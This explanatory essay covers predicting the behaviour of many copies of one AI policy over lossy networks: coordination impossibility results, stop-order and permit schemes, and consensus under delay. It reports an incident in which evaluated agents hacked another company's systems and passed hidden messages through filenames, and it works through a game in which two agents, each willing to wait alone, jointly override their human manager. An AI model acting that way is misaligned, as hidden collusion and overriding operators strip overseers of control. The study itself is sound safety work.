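# Predicting what many copies of one AI policy will do when communication is unreliable

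## Why a test of one copy does not settle what many copies will do

Training an AI model is expensive, but its owner can then run one more copy, or ten thousand, for the price of the computers they run on, and set them all to work in the same warehouse or code base. Someone then has to predict what the copies will do together, and often the only evidence comes from tests in which one copy worked alone.

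A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained model, that determines what an agent does next based on what it has observed. Each running instance of the policy is a *copy*, with its own observations and memory, and the *population* is all the copies acting in the same environment at the same time. Two copies can behave quite differently under the same policy because they have had different experiences.

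The copies also work with *partial information*, meaning each one observes only some of the facts or only some of the other copies. Similarly, a taxi driver knows the traffic on her own street but not about the jam six streets away. Drivers deal with this by radioing each other, and copies by sending messages. This introduces a second problem, *degraded communication*, which takes six main forms.

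| Form | What happens | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Random loss | Each message has some chance of vanishing, whatever happens to the others | Now and then a letter goes astray in the post |
| Burst loss | Many messages in a row vanish, then the channel recovers | A phone call cuts out for the length of a tunnel |
| Delay | The message arrives after the facts have changed | A postcard announcing a Tuesday visit comes on Wednesday |
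| Noise | The message arrives with altered content | On a bad line, a listener takes "fifteen" for "fifty" |
| Rationing | Copies can send only so much, or only so often | A walkie-talkie channel carries one voice at a time |
| Partition | The population splits into groups that cannot reach each other | A flood takes out the bridge and the phone line between two halves of a village |

An average loss rate doesn't show whether messages are lost at random or in bursts. If one message in ten is lost at random, thirty losses in a row will practically never happen, but if the same losses come in bursts, thirty in a row may happen every week. A copy that receives nothing usually can't tell which kind of failure it is facing, or whether its peer had nothing to report.

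Network engineers can correct many of these faults with methods such as checksums and retransmission. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that these methods are not enough for teams of language-model agents, because a message can arrive on time and be readable while its content is stale or incomplete.

### Requirements on one copy and requirements on all of them

A *per-copy property* is a requirement that an examiner can check by watching one copy, such as "never deletes a log". A *joint property* is a requirement on the copies together, such as "at least one copy stays on watch". A policy can meet every per-copy property required of it and still fail a joint property.

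Two guards, Ana and Ben, follow the same rule. Each radios the other when going on or off watch, and each may rest if the last message from the other was "on watch". An examiner tests Ana alone, playing Ben's part over the radio. Whenever the examiner reports that Ben is resting, Ana stays at her post, so she passes every time. One night, both guards are on watch and have told each other so. Ana radios that she is going to rest, but the message is lost. The last message Ben received from her was "on watch", so he rests too. Both guards have followed the rule, yet nobody is on watch. A one-minute delay would have had the same result if Ben had decided to rest within that minute. Testing Ana for another month would not have revealed the problem, because she followed the rule correctly.

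*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves formally that a system can be unsafe even when every agent in it is safe in isolation. It defines an agent as safe in isolation if, running alone, the agent never calls a program from a dangerous set, whatever input it starts with. The paper constructs two such agents that together form an unsafe system. Safety in this sense is therefore not *compositional*, where a compositional property is one that a system has whenever all its agents have it.

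*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering capabilities that matter only in combination. Suppose, to use an example that is not from the paper, that leaking a customer list takes both read access to the list and permission to send email outside the company. An agent with only one of these can't leak the list, but two agents can do it together if each has the one the other lacks. Both proofs use a pair of agents that differ from each other, but the problem can still arise with copies of one policy, because copies routinely hold different permissions and play different roles.

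### What a test of one copy leaves out

First, a copy in a population meets inputs that the test never contained, such as messages from peers, or silence when those messages fail to arrive. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a group of OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during cybersecurity evaluations. The agents used filenames inside a compromised package manager as a hidden message board, and one of them gave "peers doing it" as a reason to carry on with the attack. It is less clear how much the peers mattered. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and used models with reduced refusals for those evaluations. But peer influence doesn't depend on hacking.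 In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) found that conformity alone can hold a population in a state that runs against its members' own leanings.

Second, the requirement may be one that the copies can only meet together, as it was for the guards. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the word miscoordination for cases where agents share an objective but still fail to achieve it. They fine-tuned one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. Each fine-tuned model was following the convention it had learned, so a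 solo test under that convention would have revealed little wrong.

Running one policy everywhere removes that clash, since all the copies have learned to pull over to the same side. But it introduces the third gap, *correlated error*, in which copies that share a policy also share its mistakes. Suppose a policy misreads one warning label in a hundred. If three copies made their mistakes independently, all three would misread the same label one time in a million. If the mistake lies in the policy and all three see the same label, they will misread it together one time in a hundred, ten thousand times as often. A test of one copy gives an error rate of one per cent in both cases, so the operator can't use it to determine whether the copies' errors are independent or shared.

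Hammond and colleagues expected this problem to grow because a few underlying models power many agents, and they warned that faults which are tolerable in one agent may compound across many. They also criticized developers for testing their systems in isolation. Eighteen months later, Anderson could still find only two multi-agent evaluations in developers' system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. These were some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena. Anderson also argues that when something in one instance's context makes it go wrong, other instances are likely to go wrong too, so the monitor should be a different model, ideally from a different family.

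*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing all the agents together, in the configuration they will have in deployment, over many rounds of interaction, because failures of this kind take time to develop. This is good advice, and it is practical for five agents. But a full test of ten thousand could cost about as much as the deployment, so a forecast at that scale has to start from something smaller.

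### When a guarantee for one copy carries over

Some guarantees about a single copy also hold for many copies. Other copies can affect a copy only through what it observes. So if someone has shown that a copy never deletes a log, no matter what history of observations the population produces, then none of a thousand copies will delete one. Lost messages and correlated errors don't change this, because the proof already covers every history they can lead to.

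The word "any" matters there because a test only samples histories, and a solo test samples those an agent meets when running alone, not those it meets among other copies. This also resolves an apparent contradiction with *Pandora's Toolbox*, where each agent is safe on every input but the pair is unsafe. "Every input" there means every input to an agent running alone. If a policy is fixed and the pair misbehaves, one of the two must have met a history that no solo run produces.

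The second condition is that the rule each copy follows must imply the result wanted from the group. The guards' rule failed this condition. Ana and Ben obeyed it after every possible history, including the one on the bad night, but "each guard rests only if the last report from the other was 'on watch'" does not imply "someone is on watch". Even if no copy deletes a log, the logs may not survive, because one copy might move them to a temporary folder that another copy then empties.

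### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

An operator's last resort with any population of copies is to switch it off, so it matters whether willingness to be switched off carries over from one copy to many. This willingness is called *corrigibility*, a term Soares and colleagues introduced in 2015. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) repeats their definition of a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite the default incentives to resist one.

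*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) models whether an agent will defer to a human. The agent can act at once, wait for a human to approve or veto the action, or switch itself off. It is uncertain about the action's true value *u*. Acting is worth the average of *u* under the agent's belief, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, the human sees the true value and approves with probability e^(*u*/β) / (e^(*u*/β) + 1), where β measures how erratic the human is. Waiting helps because the human blocks most harmful actions, but an erratic human also blocks some good ones. The agent counts as corrigible if waiting is worth at least as much to it as acting or switching off. For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this holds exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β), so an agent that is confident enough that the action is good or bad will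 not wait.

Two agents need to be checked both individually and as a pair. Each is *individually* corrigible if it would wait when the other is off. The pair is *group* corrigible if "both wait" is a Nash equilibrium (neither agent gains by changing its own choice alone) and there is no equilibrium in which an agent would rather do something other than wait.

In the worked example, two agents under one marketing manager each control one advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget and the joint value is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to do well (mean 0.48, standard deviation 1) and the other's to do equally badly (mean −0.48), and β is 1. The first number in each cell is what agent 1 expects, and the second is what agent 2 expects.

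| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

In the right-hand column, agent 2 is absent, and agent 1 waits because waiting yields 0.49 and launching yields 0.48. The same is true for agent 2 in the bottom row, so both agents pass the individual test. When both are present, agent 1 does better by launching, whether agent 2 waits (0.41 against 0.39) or launches. The only equilibrium is the top left corner, where both override the manager. Each agent launches because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to do harm.

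This happens because agent 2's launch lowers agent 1's limit for waiting much more than it lowers the mean. Alone, the agent had a mean of 0.48, just under the limit of 0.5. When agent 2 launches, agent 1 considers the difference its own campaign makes, 0.4*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₂. That difference has mean 0.384 and variance 0.32, so the limit is 0.16, and the mean is well above it.

Corrigibility does carry over in one case, when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Agrawal and colleagues prove that an individually corrigible agent then keeps waiting whatever the other agent does. But a small departure from this sum can break the result. If there is a constant bonus of 0.15 when both act, an agent with mean 0.4 behaves as if its mean were 0.55, which is over the limit.

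The two-player game supports only limited conclusions because the agents choose simultaneously, hold fixed beliefs and cannot communicate. The result also depends partly on the human's imperfection. If the human always picked the best option and the agents knew all the values, waiting would never be the worse choice. The example can still apply to copies of one policy, since a policy that favours whichever campaign it manages would produce exactly these beliefs in two copies. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues includes a game between two nations' cyber-defence systems in which both waiting (6 points each) and both acting (3 points each) are equilibria. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each system expects the other to do, and a message could settle that if it arrived.

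### A model of the whole problem

The standard mathematical description of agents that share a goal but not their information is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. It has these parts:

- a set of *n* agents and a set of states *S* that the world can be in;
- a set of actions *A*ᵢ for each agent *i*, with the joint action **a** = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) listing what all of them do in one step;
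- transition probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *s*, **a**) for the next state;
- a private observation *o*ᵢ for each agent after each step, with joint probabilities *O*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₙ | **a**, *s*′);
- one reward *R*(*s*, **a**), the same for everyone, and a number of steps *T*.

Agent *i*'s policy δᵢ maps the agent's observations so far to its next action. The task is to choose δ₁, …, δₙ to maximize the expected total reward over *T* steps. In a population of copies, all the δᵢ are the same δ, and the copies differ only in their histories. The model already covers messages, since sending one is an action, receiving one is an observation, and the chance of loss is included in the probabilities. For the guards, *R* would be a small bonus for each guard who rests and a large penalty for any step in which both rest.

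Finding the best policies exactly is intractable in general. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is NEXP-hard even with only two agents. NEXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time by a machine that always guesses right. Some of these problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, so this one has none either, whether or not P equals NP. A single controller who sees everything can find the best policy in polynomial time.

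Their proof illustrates why the problem is hard. Two agents each learn the address of one square on a huge grid, and each must name a tile for its square without knowing the other's address. If the squares are neighbours, the tiles must match. The agents can be sure of succeeding only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the entire grid, which is exponentially larger than the description of the problem. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) notes that the hardness extends to approximate solutions.

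Predicting what an existing policy will do is easier than designing one. But an exact forecast requires following every combination of the copies' private histories. With two possible observations per step, ten copies and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Forecasters therefore approximate, using simplified models of who hears whom, measurements of how one copy responds to others, and simulations of small populations.

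When copies are identical, we can greatly reduce computation by counting how many take each action instead of tracking each copy. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) gives the example of twelve interchangeable agents, eight doing one thing and four another. All 495 ways to arrange them have the same outcome, so a single entry can represent them all. The computation needed to evaluate a policy then grows polynomially with the number of agents instead of exponentially. This works only if it doesn't matter *which* agent does what, and a partition makes it matter. Eight copies on watch may be enough if they are spread across both sides of a broken link, but if they are all on one side, they are useless to the other half of the site. Counting each side separately solves this, as long as the population splits into a few large groups rather than many small ones.

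## Rule out what no policy can guarantee when messages may be lost

Some requirements need no forecast, because no policy can meet them over a channel that loses messages. Better training and alignment don't help, since even a copy with perfect intentions can't tell whether its last message arrived. Ruling out these requirements first can save a team months of testing for a property that a half-page proof shows to be impossible.

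### The coordinated attack problem

Jim Gray formalized the *coordinated attack problem* in 1978. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) describes it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. In the version given in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), two generals camp on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at once they win, but if one attacks alone he loses. They have no plan yet, and they can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may be captured. Neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. On this night, every messenger gets through. How long will it take the generals to arrange the attack?

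They never manage it. General A proposes dawn, but he won't attack until he knows that B got the message, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B won't attack until he knows that the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge that, and so on. The proof that no cleverer scheme works goes backwards from the last message:

1. Suppose some rule works. Under it the generals sometimes attack, neither ever attacks alone, and neither attacks if no message arrives.
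2. Take a night on which both attack after seven messages have arrived, the seventh going from A to B. A can't see whether it arrived, and nothing reaches him afterwards.
3. Now imagine the same night, except that the enemy captures the seventh messenger and all later ones. A has seen exactly the same things, so he attacks. Since the rule never lets a general attack alone, B must attack too, although only six messages arrived.
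4. The same argument removes the sixth message, then the fifth, until both generals attack on a night when no message arrived. The rule in step 1 forbids this, so no such rule exists.

This result doesn't depend on who the generals are or how well they reason. It also applies to two copies that must switch to a new database at the same moment and will do so only after arranging it by message. Allowing them to act at different times doesn't help. Halpern and Moses prove that no rule can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack, except a rule under which neither ever attacks.

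### Why acknowledgements never add up to certainty

For copies to act together, each must know the plan, know that the others know it, know that the others know that it knows, and so on without end. A fact known in this way is *common knowledge*. If *E*φ means "everyone knows φ", *E*²φ means "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on, then φ is common knowledge if *E*ᵏφ is true for every *k* ≥ 1.

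Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge about what the other general knows, so a thousand acknowledgements give the generals about a thousand levels, while common knowledge requires infinitely many. Halpern and Moses prove that when messages may fail to arrive, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have done so without any messages. They also prove that whenever the generals attack under a correct rule, the attack is common knowledge. Together, these results rule out the attack.

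The theorem doesn't rule out coordination based on what the copies shared before they started. Copies of one policy start with the same rule, and if they also have a common clock, it becomes common knowledge at 02:00 that it is 02:00. They can therefore follow a rule such as "every copy pauses at 02:00 on Sunday" without exchanging messages. But such a plan can't respond to anything that one copy discovers on Saturday.

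Varying delays can prevent common knowledge even when no messages are lost. Suppose a message arrives either at once or after one second, and the sender can't tell which. Each further level of "I know that you know" then takes another second, so the sender and receiver never reach common knowledge that the message arrived. Halpern and Moses describe weaker kinds of coordination that such channels support.

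| What the channel guarantees | Strongest coordination that messages can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Every message takes exactly the same known time | All act at the same moment |
| Every message reaches all copies within ε seconds of one another | All act within ε seconds of one another |
| Every message arrives, but with no limit on the delay | All act eventually |
| Messages may vanish | No joint action that has to wait for a message |

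### How far extra rounds reduce the risk

A requirement can instead allow a small chance of disagreement. Varghese and Lynch published an algorithm for this in 1996. It runs for a fixed number of rounds *R*, and in each round every copy sends all the information it has to every other copy.

1. One copy draws a secret key, a whole number from 1 to *R*, and attaches it to its messages.
2. Each copy keeps a level, which starts at 0. It reaches level 1 when it knows every copy's vote, and level *k* + 1 when it knows that all the others have reached level *k*.
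3. After the last round, a copy acts if it knows the key, all the votes were for acting, and its level is at least as high as the key.

Two copies' levels never differ by more than one, so the copies disagree only if the key equals the higher level. Suppose *R* is 10, all messages between two copies arrive for three rounds, and then one last message gets through. One copy is then at level 4 and the other at level 3. If the key is 1, 2 or 3, both act, and if it is 5 or more, neither does. One copy acts alone only if the key is 4, which has a one in ten chance.

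The chance of disagreement is therefore at most 1/*R*, or 10% for 10 rounds and 1% for 100. Varghese and Lynch also proved that no algorithm could get below 1/(*R* + 1), and in 2026 Lehnherr and Rajsbaum closed the gap by proving that 1/*R* is the exact limit. A copy's chance of acting must be 0 when no messages arrive and 1 when all of them do. As in the generals' argument, they connect these two cases by a chain in which neighbouring cases look identical to one of the copies. If the allowed chance of disagreement is ε, the copy's chance of acting can rise by at most ε per link. The chain has *R* links, so ε must be at least 1/*R*.

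This limit applies when a single vote against must stop everyone and all must act if all vote in favour and every message arrives. It covers the worst pattern of losses, including bursts and partitions, as long as the pattern doesn't depend on the key. An attacker who could read the key could cut the connection in the round that would leave some copies acting and others not.

Independent random losses are far easier to handle. *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels*, by Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum, studies two copies that start with different preferences and must end with the same one. If each message is lost with probability *q*, and *q* is at most one half, the lowest possible probability of error after *r* rounds is *q*ʳ. With 10% loss, that is 0.1% after three rounds and one in ten billion after ten. The worst-case limit for ten rounds is 10%, so it is worth measuring whether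 losses are independent before relying on the smaller figure.

### Agreement when a copy may crash

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, also reach an impossibility result, even though they assume that no messages are lost. Their setting is *asynchronous*, meaning that messages can take any length of time to arrive. The copies must reach consensus, which has three requirements: every working copy decides, they all decide the same thing, and the decision is something that one of them proposed. They prove that no deterministic protocol can guarantee all three if even one copy might crash.

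Copies cannot tell a slow copy from a crashed one. Suppose four copies have split their votes two against two and the fifth has sent nothing. If the others wait for its vote and it has crashed, they will wait forever, but if they go ahead without it and it is only slow, it may then act on a different result. The proof shows that an unlucky sequence of delays can always leave the outcome undecided for one more step.

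The theorem rules out a guarantee of finishing, but it allows protocols that never produce conflicting decisions and nearly always finish. Such protocols keep what Bushkov and Guerraoui's *Safety-Liveness Exclusion in Distributed Computing* calls *safety* (nothing bad ever happens) and give up some *liveness* (something good eventually happens).

In practice engineers rely on two workarounds:

- **Timeouts.** A copy treats another as crashed after, say, 30 seconds of silence. It will sometimes be wrong, so the protocol has to make sure that a wrong guess costs only time. Paxos, a widely used consensus protocol, does this. As lecture slides from the University of Washington put it, only a single value is ever chosen, even if messages vanish or arrive twice, but progress depends on a majority staying present for long enough. If a partition splits 20 copies into two groups of ten, neither group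 has a majority and both come to a halt.
- **Randomness.** The theorem assumes deterministic copies. In Ben-Or's algorithm, which University of Washington's *Randomized Consensus* describes, copies that fail to agree propose random values until enough of them happen to match. This works if fewer than half of them crash. They finish with probability 1, but with no fixed deadline.

A particular policy may fail to meet a requirement even when no theorem rules it out. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer had language-model agents try to agree on a number when none of them preferred any particular number. Most failures were timeouts and stalled discussions, and few were corrupted values. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that prompted agents failed to agree even with few enough hostile members that classical algorithms are guaranteed to succeed. Wrapping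 the agents in one of those algorithms restored agreement when every agent could hear every other. This suggests using ordinary code to run the agreement procedure and the policy only to supply votes.

### Rewriting the requirement

Almeida (2013), in *Distributed Consensus with Link Failures*, divides the ways around the generals' problem into making stronger assumptions, such as that messages are lost at random, and weakening the requirements. An operator who can't improve the network can only weaken the requirements. The most useful way to do this is to replace "all copies act together" with "no copy acts unless a given condition is met". A copy can always obey the second rule by not acting.

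| First version | Replacement | Cost of a lost message |
|---|---|---|
| All copies switch to the new database together | No copy writes to the new database unless it has confirmation that every copy has stopped writing to the old one | Nobody writes for a while |
| At least one guard stays on watch | No guard rests unless he or she holds the only rest slip | Both stay awake |
| All copies stop when the operator orders it | No copy works without a permit that is still valid | Some copies stop needlessly |

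The rule in the middle row corrects the one that let two guards, Ana and Ben, both rest after a radio message was lost. Ana gives up her right to rest when she sends the slip, so the two guards never have that right at the same time. If the slip is lost, neither guard may rest, so both stay on watch. The slips need numbers so that a delayed duplicate doesn't count as a second slip. Someone also has to choose who holds the right first, because identical copies with identical histories can't make that choice without some source of difference.

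Each replacement specifies what a copy does when it hears nothing. To choose this default, the writer must decide whether acting alone or failing to act is worse, because a low rate of disagreement doesn't show which is worse. *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast* (Patt-Shamir, 2026) compares two rules for copies whose broadcasts reach either everyone or no one. Suppose some copies have seen a fault and all must decide whether to stop.

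Under the first rule, a copy stops if it knows that any copy, including itself, has seen a fault. If *d* copies have seen it, the group splits only when all *d* broadcasts are lost, which happens with probability *q*ᵈ. At a 10% loss rate, that probability is 10% if one copy has seen the fault and 1% if two have.

Under the second rule, each copy follows the majority of the reports it knows of, and in a tie it goes against its own report. With three copies and half of all broadcasts lost, the worst-case chance of a split is 37.5%, compared with 50% under the first rule. But if only one of the three copies has seen the fault and every message arrives, all three carry on, including the one that saw it. Although this avoids a split, carrying on is the worse error if the fault is dangerous.

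### A stop order for twenty copies

Suppose an operator sends a stop order to 20 copies, each message has an independent 10% chance of being lost, and a copy that receives nothing keeps working. If the operator sends the order once, all 20 copies receive it with probability 0.9²⁰, about 12%, and on average two miss it. If the operator sends it three times, each copy has a 0.001 probability of missing all three messages, so all 20 copies receive the order with probability 0.999²⁰, about 98%.

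| Times sent | All of 20 copies receive it | All of 1,000 copies receive it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | practically never |
| 2 | 82% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 98% | 37% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 99% |

If losses come in bursts, sending a message three times within one burst may do no better than sending it once, so the operator should space the attempts further apart than a burst usually lasts. Acknowledgements don't solve the two generals problem, but they help here because no copy needs to know what the others know. The operator keeps resending the message to any copy that hasn't replied.

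The copies can also pass the order on. Fraigniaud and colleagues show that if everyone who hears a message repeats it once to all the others, the chance that anyone misses it is at most *n*(1 − *p*²)ⁿ, where *n* counts everyone including the sender and *p* is the chance that a message arrives. For the operator and 20 copies, this is less than one in ten trillion. With a chance that small, a failure is more likely to come from something outside the formula, such as a broken switch that cuts off several copies at once.

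None of these methods gives certainty, and all of them fail if the network is partitioned. The operator can get certainty by having copies stop unless they hold a valid permit. Suppose the operator sends every copy a permit each minute, and each permit expires three minutes after it is sent. To stop all the copies, the operator stops sending permits. Every copy that follows the rule and has a working clock will then stop within three minutes, regardless of network conditions. This is compatible with the theorem about common knowledge, because the copies stop when no message arrives.

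The drawback is that copies sometimes stop needlessly. If 10% of messages are lost, a given copy misses three permits in a row about once every 18 hours, so one of 20 copies does so nearly every hour. If permits last six minutes, a needless stop happens among the 20 copies about once in 39 days, but the operator may have to wait six minutes for the last copy to stop.

A network failure that outlasts the permits stops all 20 copies at once, which could be worse than letting them run if one of them is watching a furnace. A copy can have a different default for each duty, so that when it receives no messages it stops deleting files but keeps watching the furnace.

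## Calculate whether the copies still agree when messages are late or missing

The impossibility results apply to copies that must act at the same moment or be sure of what the others will do. Many tasks require less, such as running a large greenhouse with twenty copies. Each copy reads one thermometer and controls the vents near it, and the vents work against each other unless the copies use roughly the same temperature. The copies can keep exchanging values and adjusting them all day, and none of them has to know when the group has reached agreement. They can still agree when messages are lost or late, but the losses and delays affect whether the values converge, how long that takes and which value the copies end up with.

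### The averaging rule

In the simplest model, each copy keeps moving its value towards the values of its *neighbours*, the copies it hears from. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, write the rule as

ẋᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is copy *i*'s value, ẋᵢ is the rate at which it changes, and the weight *a*ᵢⱼ sets how strongly neighbour *j* affects it. Suppose a copy's value is 20°C and it receives values of 24°C and 17°C from two neighbours, both with weight 1 per second. The warmer neighbour raises its value by 4°C per second and the cooler one lowers it by 3°C per second, so the value starts to rise at 1°C per second.

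When every link has the same weight in both directions, a link adds to one copy's value the same amount it subtracts from the other's, so the average of all the values never changes. If the network is also connected, meaning there is a path between any two copies, all the values converge to the average of the starting values. This suits the greenhouse because averaging many readings cancels much of the thermometers' random error.

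### How the network affects speed and stability

The *graph Laplacian*, *L*, is a matrix that records who pulls on whom. Each copy has a row. The diagonal entry is the total weight of the copy's links, and every other entry is minus the weight of the link to that copy, or 0 if there is no link. For three copies in a line, A–B–C, with weights of 1, it looks like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
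| **A** | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **B** | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **C** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The averaging rule is then ẋ = −*L*x, where x is the list of all the values. Any disagreement is a mixture of patterns that shrink at steady rates without changing shape, and these rates are the *eigenvalues* of *L*. The line has three:

- **0.** All three copies have the same value, so nothing changes.
- **1.** A is too warm, C is too cold by the same amount, and B is in the middle. This pattern lasts longest because A and C can influence each other only through B.
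- **3.** B is on one side of the average and both its neighbours are on the other. This pattern disappears fastest, since B feels two pulls in the same direction while A and C move to meet it.

A forecast needs two of the eigenvalues. The second-smallest, λ₂, determines how long agreement takes. Without delay, the disagreement shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₂*t*), and if the network has split into separate pieces, λ₂ is 0. The largest, λₙ, determines how much delay the copies can tolerate, because as delay grows, they first overcorrect the pattern of disagreement that they correct fastest.

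### The delay limit

Copies that correct their values using old information can overshoot, as you might when adjusting a shower with a slow boiler. The water is cold, so you turn the tap, and nothing happens. You turn it further, and a few seconds later the water is scalding.

Olfati-Saber and Murray calculated when this happens in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004). In their model, a copy compares its neighbour's value from τ seconds ago with its own value from τ seconds ago. On a fixed, connected network with two-way links, the copies reach the average if and only if

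τ < π / (2λₙ)

We can see why from a single pattern, whose size δ follows δ̇(*t*) = −λδ(*t* − τ), where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. A steady swing, δ(*t*) = cos(λ*t*), solves this equation when λτ = π/2, because its rate of change is −λ sin(λ*t*) and delaying a cosine by a quarter of a cycle turns it into a sine. The swings persist at that delay, die out at shorter delays, and grow at longer ones. As τ increases, the pattern with the largest eigenvalue reaches this limit first.

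Suppose each of *n* copies receives values from all the others, with weights of 1 per second and values 0.1 seconds old. Every eigenvalue except 0 equals *n*, so the delay limit is π/(2*n*). The limit is 0.105 seconds for 15 copies, so they agree, but 0.098 seconds for 16, so they don't. The disagreement halves about every 0.2 seconds with ten copies and every two seconds with 15, but doubles every five seconds with 16. A team that tested ten copies would see quick agreement and might not realize that adding six more would prevent it.

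Dividing every weight by the number of copies makes every eigenvalue except 0 equal to 1, so the copies tolerate 1.57 seconds of delay however many there are. The Kuramoto model, which describes how oscillators such as flashing fireflies synchronize, also divides the strength of each link by the number of oscillators. *Synchronization in complex networks* (Arenas, Díaz-Guilera and colleagues, 2008) explains that this keeps the model well behaved as the population grows. A copy of a trained policy might respond to either the number or the proportion of peers who disagree with it. If it responds to the number, the same proportion of disagreement influences it more in a larger population.

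| Network | Copies | λ₂ | λₙ | Delay limit | Time to cut disagreement to 1%, without delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all, weight 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0.105 s | 0.3 s |
| All-to-all, weight 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0.098 s | 0.3 s |
| All-to-all, weight 1/*n* | any number | 1 | 1 | 1.57 s | 4.6 s |
| Ring, weight 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 4 | 0.39 s | 12 s |
| Ring, weight 1 | 100 | 0.004 | 4 | 0.39 s | 19 minutes |
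| One hub linked to all the others, weight 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 0.098 s | 4.6 s |

On a ring, where each copy receives messages only from the two beside it, the delay limit stays near 0.39 seconds however many copies there are. But information has to travel around the ring, so 100 copies take about a hundred times as long to agree as ten. If the greenhouse temperature changes every few minutes, 100 copies will never catch up with it, although the theorem correctly predicts that they would agree if it stopped changing.

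A few long-distance links can make agreement much faster. Olfati-Saber and colleagues simulated 100 agents with 300 links. When they rewired some of the links at random, the agents agreed about 22 times faster than when each was linked only to its nearest neighbours. With only nearest-neighbour links, the network needed 1,000 links to reach a similar speed. Olfati-Saber and colleagues also warn against hubs, because a copy with very many links makes the network less tolerant of delay. In the table, 16 copies arranged around a hub tolerate no more delay than 16 that are all linked to one another, and they take longer to agree.

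Copies that update in rounds can overshoot even if no message is late. For example, suppose each copy adds up the differences between its neighbours' values and its own in every round, then moves by a tenth of the total. If 20 copies all hear one another and their average is 20°, a copy at 23° jumps to 17°, then back to 23°, and keeps alternating. With 19 copies the values settle, and with 21 the swings grow. If every link has weight 1, any fraction smaller than one divided by the largest number of neighbours that any copy has is safe.

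### Why some papers find no delay limit

Other papers prove that copies agree however long the delay is, provided it has some upper limit. They aren't contradicting Olfati-Saber and Murray, because they assume that only the neighbours' values are late. The copy compares them with its own *current* value:

ẋᵢ(*t*) = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ (*x*ⱼ(*t* − τ) − *x*ᵢ(*t*))

A copy following this rule always moves towards values that its neighbours recently held, so it can't overshoot all of them. Proskurnikov and Calafiore (2023), in *Delay Robustness of Consensus Algorithms*, track the highest and lowest values that any agent has held over a recent window as long as the maximum delay. The highest never rises and the lowest never falls, and if information keeps spreading through the network, the gap between them closes.

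Xiao and Wang, in *Asynchronous Consensus in Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a similar result for agents that each update at their own irregular times, with changing links and varying delays. They also suggest that when messages carry timestamps, an agent should ignore any message older than the latest one it has from the same sender. This speeds up agreement and adds almost no overhead.

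Tolerating delay in this way may lead the copies to agree on the wrong value. Olfati-Saber and colleagues note that the average can drift when only the neighbours' values are late. If the delay τ is constant and the values were steady beforehand, each copy's starting value counts in proportion to 1 + *d*τ, where *d* is the total weight of its links. With a one-second delay and nine copies each linked only to a hub, with weight 1, the hub's value counts for 36% of the result instead of 10%.

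So the forecaster has to find out whether a copy's information about *itself* is late. A language-model agent that reads old messages from its peers usually knows its own current position. But if it takes everyone's values, including its own, from a shared dashboard that refreshes once a minute, the delay limit applies. Lu, Atay and Jost (2009), in *Consensus and Synchronization in Discrete-Time Networks of Multi-Agents with Stochastically Switching Topologies*, found another effect for agents that update in steps. When the agents' own values were late too, certain patterns of delay made the group cycle endlessly. For example, if every value a copy uses is exactly one step old, even-numbered steps depend only on earlier even-numbered steps, and odd ones only on earlier odd ones. The copies could then agree with each other at every step but never settle, because they all say 18° at even steps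 and 22° at odd steps.

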